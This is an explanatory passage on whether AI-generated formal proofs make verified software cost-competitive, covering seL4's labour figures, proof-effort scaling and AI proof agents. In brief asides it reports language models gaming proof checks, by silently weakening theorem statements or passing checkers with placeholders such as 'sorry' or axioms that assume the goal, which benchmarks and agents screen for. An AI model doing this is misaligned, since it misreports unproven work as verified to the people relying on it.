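# Whether AI-written proofs make formally checkable work economically competitive

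## Checkable work and the objection that it costs too much

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or other artifact has a stated property for every input the statement covers, and having a machine check the proof. It differs from testing, where a programmer runs the program on some inputs and checks the outputs. Researchers have built verification tools since the 1960s, yet industrial programmers rarely use them. The usual explanation is that verification costs too much. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Wayne considers this roughly true but thinks it explains little.

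The question of cost matters more now that large language models can write the proofs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verification used to be impractical for most projects because it took years of expert effort, but this is no longer the case. If so, the old argument about safety that whoever insists on proof will lose to competitors who do without it may need revising.

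### A sorting function and its proof

A function that sorts a list of numbers should return 1, 2, 3 when given 3, 1, 2. *Insertion Sort* (2020), a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, presents this case, which is small but has all the parts of a verification.

The *specification* is the precise statement of the property that someone wants to prove. Here it has two conditions. The output must be in order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. The output must also be a rearrangement of the input: the same numbers, each appearing as often as before. If f stands for the function, the specification is

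for every list a, f(a) is in order and f(a) is a rearrangement of a.

It is easy to forget to require that a sorting function's output be a rearrangement of its input. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on software security, gives the example of a function that returns 0, 0, 0 for every list. One could write a valid proof that this function always returns an ordered list, even though the function is useless.

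A *proof* is an argument that the program meets its specification, in a formal language where each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Insertion sort works the way many people sort a hand of cards. The program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest by the same method, then slots the first number back in where it fits. The proof needs two facts about the slotting-in:

- Inserting a number into a list gives a rearrangement of that number together with the list.
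- Inserting a number into a list that is already in order gives a list in order.

Each of these is a *proof goal*, a statement that somebody has to prove to complete the full proof. The rest is induction on the length of the list. The program trivially sorts an empty list correctly. If it sorts every list of length n correctly, then it also sorts every list of length n + 1 correctly, because the only extra work is one insertion. It therefore sorts lists of any length correctly. The chapter also has an ordinary test, which runs the program on one list of eleven numbers and confirms the answer for that list.

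People write such specifications and proofs in a *proof assistant*, software such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean. A proof assistant shows what remains to be proved and can fill in routine steps. It contains a *proof checker*, or kernel, a small program that accepts only valid proof steps. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a kernel should be a few thousand lines of code, small enough for a person to audit completely. Anyone who doubts Lean's kernel can run a different one on the same proof. A Lean (2026) presentation lists independent kernels in several programming languages, and if two of them give different results, that reveals a bug that running either one alone would not.

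Finding a proof is laborious and uncertain, whereas checking a finished one is mechanical. An author may try several approaches that fail, and Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists.

### What changes when a task comes with a proof

*Formal restructuring* means recasting a task so that a trusted proof checker can accept or reject its output. For example, a client who wants a sorting function provides the two-condition specification and asks for both a function and a proof that it meets the specification. The client then runs the checker and doesn't have to read the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the function meets the specification, whether its author was a careful expert, a careless student or an AI system with some reason to deceive.

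Formal proofs appeal to people who worry about AI-written work because a proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a developer of the CertiRocq verified compiler, argues that the user has to trust the specification and the proof checker but not the language model. The physicist Max Tegmark describes the same arrangement in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, where the human writes the specification and the AI returns both the code and the proof. Proposals for provably safe AI would extend this arrangement from programs to AI systems' actions in the world.

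In practice, the client relies on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the hardware and the mathematical model of the programming language or machine, as well as the checker and the specification.

The other qualification is that the client has to keep control of the specification. The CertiRocq developer warns that language models sometimes silently weaken the statement of a theorem to make it easier to prove. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They had to screen every answer for ways around the checker, such as Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. They also inspected a sample of the specifications by hand and found a few that a trivial program could satisfy, much like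 the function that always returns zeros.

No checker can catch that last kind of mistake. *Insertion Sort* warns that one can prove that a program satisfies its specification but not that the specification is the right one. As a partial remedy, the chapter defines "in order" in two ways, by comparing neighbours and by comparing every pair of positions, and has the reader prove that the definitions agree. Their agreement raises confidence in the specification but does not prove it right. Although the definitions are equivalent, proving insertion sort correct is easy from one and hard from the other.

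### The competitiveness objection

The *competitiveness objection* is the claim that work restructured to be formally checkable is too slow or costly to compete with work done without proofs. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines whose proof took 20 person-years. The objection combines two complaints, and cheaper proofs address one more fully than the other.

One objection to checkable work is that it costs too much to produce. Somebody has to write the specification, find the proof and repair it when the program changes, which takes money and time that a rival can spend on something else.

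The other complaint is that a proved program may run slower or do less, even if the proof is free. The sorting specification above sets no limit on running time, so a function that took a year to sort ten numbers could satisfy it. Insertion sort is easier to prove correct than the faster methods, and it may be the quickest choice for short lists. But its running time grows with the square of the list's length. Sorting a million numbers takes it roughly a trillion steps, while a method such as mergesort needs about twenty million. A firm that shipped insertion sort because it was easier to prove correct would lose customers with long lists, however little the proof had cost.

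*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, can produce slower code than its competitors because some of their aggressive optimizations haven't been verified. It also describes miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, but programs built for the popular OpenSSL library would need rewriting to use it, and few have switched. However, engineers at Amazon's cloud division found that verification gave them the confidence to try optimizations they would otherwise have thought too risky.

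AI safety researchers had already made much the same distinction in a different setting, while asking which methods of building safe AI anyone would use. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates "training competitiveness" from "performance competitiveness". Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training process without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system does the jobs people want done. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, makes time a separate category, since a system can be cheap and good and still arrive too late. In a winner-take-all race, a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

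People may drop a safety method that costs too much. The extra cost of aligning an AI system, or getting it to do what people intend, is usually called the *alignment tax*. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't sustain a significant tax unless someone enforces common standards. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a language model, because customers can switch suppliers so easily. He cites OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as an example. It launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though Leike notes that this is only a correlation because the products differed in other ways. A company with no rivals would still face some of the same pressure, since every day of delay costs it sales.

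Leike also shows how to express lost quality as extra computation. If a safer model needs T% more computation to match the unsafe one, the tax is T%. Having to run the model twice and keep the better answer is therefore a tax of 100%. The same conversion works for some verified programs, whose users can make up for slower code with faster hardware, but it doesn't work when a program lacks a feature.

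The strength of the objection depends on how much more checkable work costs. Kokotajlo states the objection in a very general form, which is that at least one competitor will be willing to cut corners and will gain an advantage by it. But he points out that the advantage may be small, and a small advantage would decide the outcome only if competition were extremely intense. The objector therefore has to show that proof costs more than a firm can absorb.

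The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between reducing the tax and finding ways to pay it, for instance by helping competitors coordinate so that they all pay. AI-written proofs are an attempt to reduce the tax, while a law requiring verified software would be a way to pay it.

### Kleppmann's argument

In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann made a short and influential case for the reduction. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues in four steps that AI will bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

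He begins with why so few people verify anything. For most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the expected cost of the proof techniques that would eliminate them. Part of the reason is that bugs are what economists call a negative externality: the developer makes them and the users suffer from them. In symbols, let B be the expected cost of the bugs that a proof would remove, s the share of it that falls on the developer, and C the cost of verification. A developer who looks only at the money verifies when

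sB > C.

Kleppmann thinks that C would have been too large for most systems even if developers had borne the whole cost of their bugs (s = 1).

AI lowers C. When Kleppmann wrote, coding assistants had become good at writing proofs as well as programs. A specialist still had to guide them, but he extrapolated to full automation within a few years. He considers proof one of the best uses for language models because their fabrications do little harm there. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the AI generates another.

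AI also raises the need for proof. In a note announcing the essay, Kleppmann wrote that a person who generates code with AI and then reviews it carefully by hand saves little time overall. A proof would let that person skip the review, so the saved labour would be added to sB on the left side of the inequality. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, uses arithmetic from Dijkstra to show why code that is nearly always right isn't good enough. If each module of a program independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a program of 1,000 modules has a 37% chance of being correct throughout, and one of 5,000 modules has a chance below 1%.

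Once proofs are automatic, the hard part is the specification, because the properties proved may not be the ones people cared about. Kleppmann grants that reading and writing specifications takes expertise and careful thought, but holds that it is vastly easier and quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could help by translating specifications between formal and ordinary language. The translation might lose some of the meaning, but he considers that risk manageable.

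Meyer also wants to combine AI with verification, but he maintains that developing requirements, especially formal ones, is as hard as developing programs. This is compatible with Kleppmann's position, because Kleppmann compares the specification with a handwritten proof and Meyer compares it with the program. When a proof is many times longer than its program, a specification can be as hard to write as the program and still much easier than the proof. The sharper disagreement is between Meyer and de Moura, who says that writing a specification is easier than writing the optimized implementation.

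### The argument as five premises

Kleppmann set out to predict that verification will spread. To conclude that AI removes the competitiveness objection takes a somewhat longer argument, with five premises:

1. Proof labour was most of the cost of verified work.
2. AI removes most of that labour.
3. What remains to be paid is small, or also falls.
4. The gains exceed the remaining cost for whoever pays it.
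5. The tasks that matter can be recast so that a proof checker can judge the result.

Advocates tend to argue both that cost has kept formal verification rare and that AI lowers that cost. De Moura writes that cost has always been the obstacle, because handwritten proofs were too expensive to apply broadly, and that AI changes the economics. Bursuc and colleagues write that verification is rare because it takes much more human labour than programming, and they assume that AI will soon cut the cost dramatically.

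The third premise is needed because of simple arithmetic. Suppose proof labour makes up a share p of the total cost and AI divides that labour by k. The new total, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − p) + p/k.

In a made-up example where proofs account for a share p = 0.9 of the total cost and AI cuts their cost by a factor of k = 100, the total falls to about 11% of what it was. If p is 0.5 instead, it falls only to about half. Even if proofs were free, the total couldn't fall below 1 − p of the original, the share spent on specifications, the trusted base, upkeep and running the checker.

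AI also lowers the cost of unverified work, so AI-written proofs must reduce the cost of verified work further to make it competitive. De Moura mentions a C compiler of 100,000 lines that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000, without a proof of correctness. Verified work now has to compete with prices like that, so even a cost far below seL4's may not be low enough.

De Moura takes the strongest position on the fourth premise. He argues that once AI produces verified software as easily as unverified software, verification stops being an added cost and speeds up development, because it replaces months of testing and qualification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* raises a difficulty with the words "whoever pays". Verifying a widely used open-source library would benefit all its users, but the cost would fall mainly on its maintainers, a problem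 that a lower cost reduces but does not remove.

The fifth premise is about scope. Sorting makes formal specification look easy because two short conditions capture nearly everything anyone wants from the output. A web browser, however, deals with people and other systems, and its developers would struggle to list all the behaviour they want from it, let alone state it formally.

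## What proof cost when people wrote it: seL4 and other verified systems

The first premise is that proof labour made up most of the cost of verified work. The usual evidence is seL4, a microkernel, or an operating-system core cut down to the code that must run with full control of the hardware. Device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished the main proof in July 2009 and published unusually detailed labour figures. Even so, accounts variously put the effort at 11, 12, 20 or 25 person-years, and some of these figures seem to support the premise more strongly than others.

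### What the team proved

The property is *functional correctness*, which means the C program never does anything its specification rules out. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes three versions of the kernel, each more detailed than the one above it.

The top version is the abstract specification, which is 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. It describes what each operation does without specifying how. For example, the scheduler is the part of the kernel that decides which thread (a running sequence of a program's instructions) gets the processor next. In the abstract specification, it can pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing.

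The middle version, the executable specification, settles the choices the top version leaves open. For example, the scheduler keeps a queue for each priority level, and threads at the same level take turns. The team wrote this version as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The bottom version is the C program, 8,700 lines with pointers and arrays, which the team wrote by hand for speed.

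A lower version *refines* a higher one if everything it can do is something the higher one allows. To prove this, the team defined a relation R that links a state s of the lower version to a state σ of the higher one when both represent the same situation. They then proved, for every operation:

if R(s, σ) holds and the lower version can move from s to s′, then the higher version can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

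If the two versions start in linked states, they stay linked however long the system runs, so the higher version can do whatever the lower one does. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C program refines the executable one, so the C program also refines the abstract specification.

Most of the difficulty lies in the *invariants*, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. For instance, the scheduler's queues repeat information that the threads already hold, so that the kernel can find it quickly. The team had to prove that the two copies always agree. This meant examining more than the functions that change the queues, because a stray pointer elsewhere in the kernel might corrupt them. The executable specification needed about 80 such invariants. Proving them took 80% of the effort of the first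 refinement proof, leaving 20% for the correspondence between the two versions.

The proof covers about 7,500 lines of C. It assumes that the C compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. The team later spent about two person-years extending the proof to the compiled machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

### Where the person-years went

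*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) gives the fullest account of the labour. The figures for the original kernel and its correctness proof are rough estimates, which the team describes as conservative, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Work | Person-years | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design, Haskell prototype, documentation, testing | 2.0 | 9% |
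| C program | 0.2 | 1% |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 | 1% |
| Executable specification (setting up the translator) | 0.2 | 1% |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 | 35% |
| Proof that the C program refines the executable specification | 3 | 13% |
| Proof tools, libraries and general frameworks | 9 | 40% |
| Total | 22.7 | 100% |

The commonly quoted totals come from adding up different rows:

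- **11 person-years** covers the two refinement proofs and nothing else.
- **About 12** is the figure for the kernel verification itself that Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, gives. He doesn't itemise it, but the refinement proofs and the two specifications together come to 11.5.
- **20** (more exactly 20.5) adds the tools and libraries. It leaves out the design and coding of the kernel.
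- **25** has two definitions. Klein uses it for the verification alone, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. On the team's web page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, 25 also covers the design and programming of the kernel.

Most of the disagreement is about the nine person-years spent on tools, including a precise model of how C programs use memory and a library for reasoning about fixed-size machine numbers. That time belongs in the total for seL4, since nobody could have done the proof without the tools, but counting all of it would overstate the effort needed for a second kernel, which could reuse them.

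The team estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years, or 8 including building the kernel. This assumes the same method, and Klein, who gave a range of 8 to 10, added that it assumes the same team. The team was best placed to make this forecast, but they also wanted others to adopt their method.

Once the correctness proof existed, further proofs took much less effort. The team proved integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission, for the abstract specification and used the refinement theorems to carry the result down to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, which the team estimated was about a tenth of the effort of proving it directly about the code. Confidentiality, meaning that information does not leak, took 40.7 person-months. Nearly half of that went into resolving choices the abstract specification had left open and repairing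 the proofs that depended on it.

### From person-years to dollars

Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at $362 per line of C, or about $3.1 million for 8,700 lines. This covers all 22.7 person-years of work, including the tools and the programming. Repeating the work in 8 person-years would cost $127 per line.

Klein had earlier put the cost at $700 a line for 25 person-years, and under $350 a line for the 12 person-years spent on the kernel proof. The lower figure is close to the later $362 only by coincidence, because it covers about half as much labour at roughly $250,000 a person-year, while the later figure works out at about $140,000 a person-year. Converting labour to dollars therefore adds an uncertainty of nearly a factor of two that is unrelated to proof.

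The team often compared these figures with the cost of certification. The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying the security of software, with seven levels of assurance. Level 6 certification costs $1,000 a line by an industry rule of thumb, or $8.7 million for a program the size of seL4. The team's first paper gave the figure as $10,000 a line, which the 2014 paper corrects as a typo. Neither level 6 nor level 7 requires a formal proof about the code.

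On those numbers, the proof was cheaper than certification and gave a stronger guarantee. But Klein concedes that the comparison isn't entirely fair. Certification concerns mainly security properties, and its price includes much besides verification. A kernel with a proof would still need certification if its customers demanded it. And $1,000 a line is the price in a small and very expensive market, so beating it is little evidence that proofs would be competitive for ordinary software.

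Pistachio, an unverified microkernel of the same family, is a better comparison for the competitiveness objection. Experienced researchers at Karlsruhe built it in about 6 person-years. Gernot Heiser, one of the leaders of the seL4 work, wrote in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio. He puts seL4's cost at under $400 a line excluding one-off tools, but the $362 figure in the 2014 paper includes them. seL4 took 3.8 times as much labour as Pistachio with the tools and 2.3 times as much without them, and the lower figure fits Heiser's range.

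Two other baselines could also be used. One is the 2.2 person-years the team spent designing and writing seL4. The other is 4 person-years, the estimate for a kernel of this size from SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the number of lines of code. The table shows how many times more labour the verified kernel took than each baseline.

| Labour for the verified kernel | Against seL4's own design and code (2.2) | Against SLOCCount's estimate (4) | Against Pistachio (6) |
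| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All work, 22.7 person-years | 10.3 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Without tools and libraries, 13.7 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Team's forecast for a second kernel, 8 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

So the premium for proof ranged from a third to tenfold, depending on the baseline and on who pays for the tools. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, put the cost at about five times that of good ordinary engineering, which is close to the entry comparing all work with SLOCCount's estimate.

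Heiser points out that Pistachio's 6 person-years exclude the later hunt for bugs. Its designers also experimented less than seL4's did. Both points narrow the real gap in effort between the two kernels. But 6 person-years may be too high an estimate for an unverified kernel, since the seL4 team designed and coded theirs in 2.2. The team credits its Haskell prototype with that saving and recommends the method even to people who have no interest in proof. If the team is right, a competitor could use the same method, skip the proof and spend about 2.2 person-years.

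Even people close to the project disagreed about whether the premium was acceptable. Klein called the cost substantial and concluded that the approach did not suit casual software development. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues said in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014) that affordability was no longer a barrier. They put the cost of verified critical code at $200 to $400 a line. Their main evidence was seL4's actual cost of $362 a line, plus $78 for the security proofs. They had critical systems in mind, and several of them worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on such kernels.

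### How proof effort grows with size

A cost per line suggests that a program twice as long costs twice as much to verify. The seL4 records point to something worse.

Klein and colleagues summarise three studies of these records in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*. The first found that the size of the specification for each kernel operation grows in proportion to the size of the C code that implements it. *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, by Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, had found that specifications predicted code size well, while a standard industrial measure based on what users require of a program predicted it poorly.

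The second study compared the length of each major proof with the weeks of work it took. The relation was again nearly linear, with an R² of 0.91, meaning that a straight line accounts for 91% of the variation. Proof length is therefore a tolerable proxy for labour, at least within one project.

The third study asked what determines the length of a proof. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate statements from which a large proof is built) and about 215,000 lines of proof. Four sets of lemmas came from seL4 and two from other large verification projects. They measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct definitions that it depends on. In all six sets the length of the proof grew with the square of that number:

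L ≈ c·n²,

where n is the size of the statement, L is the number of lines needed to prove it, and c is a constant that differs from project to project. The curve accounts for between 69% and 94% of the variation. A statement that involves twice as many definitions thus needs about four times as much proof.

Heiser finds this intuitive. Proving that a program preserves an invariant means considering all the data that could affect the invariant and all the code that could change that data, and both grow with the program.

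Together, the studies suggest that effort grows with the square of a program's size. A program of a million lines is 115 times as large as one of 8,700, so it would take about 13,000 times the effort, or more than 140,000 person-years instead of 11. This is not a forecast, but it helps explain why Klein thought it infeasible to fully verify systems with millions of lines.

This reasoning has several weaknesses. Matichuk and colleagues got the good fit only after removing from each statement the definitions that its proof never used, which can't be identified until the proof exists. With the raw counts, the relation was much weaker in most of the projects. Also, no one had shown that the size of a lemma correlates with the size of a whole specification. When other researchers checked about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, the quadratic relation held well in only about 50 of them, though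 those tended to be about software, which is somewhat reassuring.

The square law also implies a remedy. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser works out what happens if a specification of size S splits into k independent modules. Each module has a specification of size S/k, so the total cost is proportional to

k·(S/k)² = S²/k.

Splitting a system into ten modules would, in theory, cut the cost of proof to a tenth. Real savings would be smaller, because the modules' specifications together are larger than the original specification and someone has to prove that the modules work together. Heiser doubts that seL4 could benefit, since almost everything in a microkernel depends on everything else. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier to split.

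A small experiment supports him. The seL4 group designed a programming language called Cogent, whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C code matches the Cogent program. They used it to write a file system, which is more modular than a kernel, and verified two of its operations. Heiser's 2016 article gives the effort as 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. He warns against reading much into this, since the verified operations came to only 500 lines. The Cogent file systems also used about twice as much processor time as ones handwritten in C. In 2016 he was confident the cost gap between verified and ordinary software would close within a few years. By 2025 he didn't expect anyone to verify a comparable kernel at significantly lower cost any time soon.

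### Other verified systems

CompCert, the verified C compiler, is a useful contrast to seL4, whose cost might reflect the peculiarities of one kernel or one team. CompCert is proved to produce machine code that behaves as the source program does. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, reported in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. About three-quarters of those lines were proof, 14% were the compiler's own algorithms, and 10% were definitions of the languages involved.

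IronFleet, from Microsoft Research, is a pair of systems that run across several computers, one of which keeps copies of a service consistent when machines fail. Its developers proved that the systems behave correctly and eventually answer requests. They reported that the work took about 3.7 person-years, including the time spent inventing the method. They wrote in Dafny, a language that uses an automatic solver for each proof goal, so the programmer supplies hints and invariants rather than every step.

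Project Everest, a collaboration led by Microsoft Research and the French institute Inria, set out to verify the software behind secure web connections, including miTLS. The properties to be proved range from correct arithmetic in encryption routines to the security of the whole protocol. The ten years of work on miTLS are calendar time, so they can't be compared with seL4's person-years.

CompCert and IronFleet took much less effort than seL4's 20 person-years, partly because of better tools and partly because the theorems differ. A compiler transforms its input in a sequence of separate passes, so its developers can prove each pass correct on its own. The seL4 team had to prove its invariants across a whole kernel full of shared data.

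Researchers often ignore such differences and compare systems by proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof per line of program. Heiser attacks this habit in a 2025 article, starting with a table from a recent peer-reviewed paper that he doesn't name. The table lists a ratio of 20 for seL4 and ratios between 5 and 15 for newer systems, which makes it seem that verification has become several times more efficient.

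His main argument uses the sorting function again. A proof that the code meets both conditions of the specification is longer than a proof that it meets only the ordering condition, so its ratio of proof to code is higher, yet it is more valuable. A low ratio can therefore be a sign of a weak specification. He adds that dividing proof size by program size makes sense only if the two grow in proportion, which they do not.

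Heiser collected the underlying figures from the systems' developers. CertiKOS is another operating-system kernel, SeKVM is a verified core for running virtual machines, and Ironclad is a set of secure applications from the same tradition as IronFleet. Sizes are in thousands of lines. The last column, calculated from his figures, is the proof size divided by the square of the specification size, a ratio that would be constant under a quadratic law.

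| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

SeKVM seems three times as efficient as seL4 by proof-to-code ratio, but slightly worse on the quadratic measure. Ironclad, the only system here that relied on automatic solvers, does best on both measures. Heiser accepts that automation reduces effort where it works, but he thought there was almost no chance that it would soon handle anything as complex as seL4. By automation he meant the solvers behind tools like Dafny, not language models.

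Heiser has an interest in a measure that makes seL4 look good, and four systems are too few to establish a quadratic law, especially when CertiKOS deviates from it by a factor of six or seven. But his negative point doesn't depend on that law. Anyone who claims that a new method has made proof cheaper has to show that the specification was equally demanding. Counting lines of proof will be even less informative when a machine writes them, because the count will no longer reflect how long people worked.

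He also corrects a common summary of seL4, that it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Some of those lines were generated automatically, and people wrote about 165,000. The team's own web page makes the same mistake, describing all 200,000 as manually written.

### How much of the cost was proof labour

Whether proof took most of the effort on seL4 depends on how the tools are counted. Excluding work on the tools, the refinement proofs took 11 of 13.7 person-years, so the share p in the earlier formula is about 0.8. If that work is included as a separate category, p falls to 0.48. If it counts as proof labour, p rises to 0.88. The first figure seems the best guide to a new project, which could start with the existing tools but would still need some new ones. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) describes a language for writing reusable proof procedures, and applying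 it to the seL4 proofs reduced their size and the effort they required. The line between making tools and writing proofs is therefore partly a matter of choice.

The 0.5 person-years for specifications is probably too low. During the first refinement proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof more convenient. Some of the eight person-years in the proof row therefore went into specification and design, because the team was still working out what the kernel should do, but the records do not separate this work from the proving. The split is also unclear for the Haskell prototype, which the table lists as kernel development although it also became the executable specification.

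If the quadratic relation is even roughly right, p depends on program size, because code and specification grow in proportion to each other while proof grows with the square of their size. For a kernel twice the size of seL4, the 2.7 person-years of code and specification would double to 5.4 and the 11 person-years of proof would quadruple to 44, making proof 89% of the total. Proof would be a smaller share in small programs and in large ones that divide cleanly into modules.

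The team also designed seL4 for proof from the start. The verified version runs on a single processor and keeps interrupts off most of the time the kernel is running, so the team hardly had to reason about several things happening at once. The programmers avoided parts of C that complicate proofs, such as calls through function pointers. They let programs outside the kernel decide how to allocate memory, and they changed the code when the proof team asked. Most existing software was not written this way, and verifying it as it stands would presumably take more proof labour per line.

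The team saved some proof labour by accepting a slower kernel. The 2014 paper reports that sending a message through the verified fast route took 227 processor cycles, against 188 for the best unverified version. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version correct, but expected diminishing returns from re-verifying. The longest possible delay before the kernel responded to an interrupt was about ten times what seemed achievable. Shortening it would have meant allowing interrupts at more points, and most of the extra invariants would have been hard and laborious to prove. The table of person-years leaves out proofs that the team decided not to attempt, so it understates how much the effort of proof shaped seL4.

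The premise holds well, then, for the kind of work that made formal verification famous for its expense: full functional correctness, proved by experts in an interactive proof assistant, about code they could design with verification in mind. About four-fifths of the labour specific to seL4 went into its proofs, and CompCert's line counts show a similar proportion. These figures cover only the first complete proof, not the work of keeping it valid as the kernel changed. They also come from teams that chose software they could specify. The abstract specification of seL4 took only about four person-months, for a kernel based on the existing L4 family of designs.

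## How AI systems write proofs and what each proof costs

Proofs took about four-fifths of the labour specific to seL4, so an AI system that could write them might remove most of the cost of such a project. Most of the evidence on whether AI can do this comes from experiments on single proof goals. Researchers take a finished verification project, delete the proofs but keep the statements, and measure how many proofs a language model can write, how long it takes and what it costs.

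### The loop of proposing, checking and repairing

Most of these systems work by trial and error against a proof checker. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes Aria, a simple system for the Rocq proof checker. A driver program picks a lemma and prompts Claude Opus 4.7, running inside an ordinary coding tool, to prove it. The model reads the source file, finds the lemma and the definitions it uses, and writes a proof. Rocq checks the proof one step at a time. If a step fails, the driver sends back the line number, the error message and whatever remained to be proved at that line. The model then revises its proof with its earlier attempts still in its context. This continues until Rocq accepts the proof or the model has used thirty retries.

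Suppose the goal is to prove that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. A proof splits the conclusion into Q and P and derives each from the hypotheses. If the model uses the hypothesis P to prove Q, the proof checker returns an error message showing which line failed and that Q is still unproved there. This identifies the step to change, which a bare rejection would not.

A model can also pass the checker without proving the goal. Aria therefore blocks any edit that adds an axiom assuming the goal or uses Rocq's command for leaving a proof unfinished, and it checks that no lemma is missing. It also stops any proof step that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some automatic search commands never finish.

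Feedback from the proof checker matters more than the number of tries. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested several models on formal versions of problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate mathematics competition. With 20 independent tries and no feedback, each model solved about 5% of a sample of 100 problems. With feedback over up to 50 rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7% of the full set. Most of the gain came from the checker's error messages. Keeping notes on failed attempts also helped, and a tool for searching the library of known theorems helped somewhat less.

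Hard goals often need a *helper lemma*, an intermediate fact that isn't in the library yet. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents LemmaNet, an agent that finds such lemmas by reading the program. One example is a Linux kernel function that converts hexadecimal text to binary, whose proof needs the fact that the reading position never falls behind its starting point. This is obvious to a programmer, because the position only moves forward. But the tool that turns C code into proof goals expresses it as a long formula about memory addresses and integer sizes, which earlier agents struggled to prove.

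LemmaNet writes a short version of the goal, which guides it to two helper lemmas. One is that if one address is at or before another, both lie in the same block of memory. The other is that moving the later address forward keeps the two in order. It then uses these lemmas to prove the original formula. The short version never enters the final proof, so a mistake in it can't make the result wrong, though it can waste effort. LemmaNet outperformed two earlier agents by 26.8% to 51.7% on goals from sources that included Linux modules and a parser for security certificates.

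A system without a budget would search forever for a proof of a false goal. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that runs two counterexample finders on every intermediate goal and abandons any line of proof that has led to a false one. Benchmarks contain few false goals because they consist mostly of goals that people have already proved. In a real project, many goals start out false, as the seL4 team found when its proofs exposed bugs in its specifications. Benchmark prices leave out the cost of running an AI system on such goals before someone corrects them.

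### Cost per proved goal

The useful price is the spending on all attempts, failures included, divided by the number of goals proved. If an attempt costs c on average and a fraction s of attempts succeed, each proved goal costs

c/s.

Counting only successful attempts can greatly understate the cost of a proof. Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, stopped one test of an Amazon proof agent after 31 goals because it had already cost more than $1,500. The agent had proved 15 of the goals, at an average cost of $32 each. Including the failed attempts, the cost was more than $100 per proved goal.

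*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed prices for proofs about real software. It contains 849 tasks taken from eight systems written in the programming language Rust, including an operating system, a memory allocator and storage software. People had verified these systems with Verus, which, like Dafny, relies on an automatic solver guided by the programmer's hints. Each task is one function or lemma without its proof. The average task comes with 498 lines of specification, and the original developers needed 54 lines of proof.

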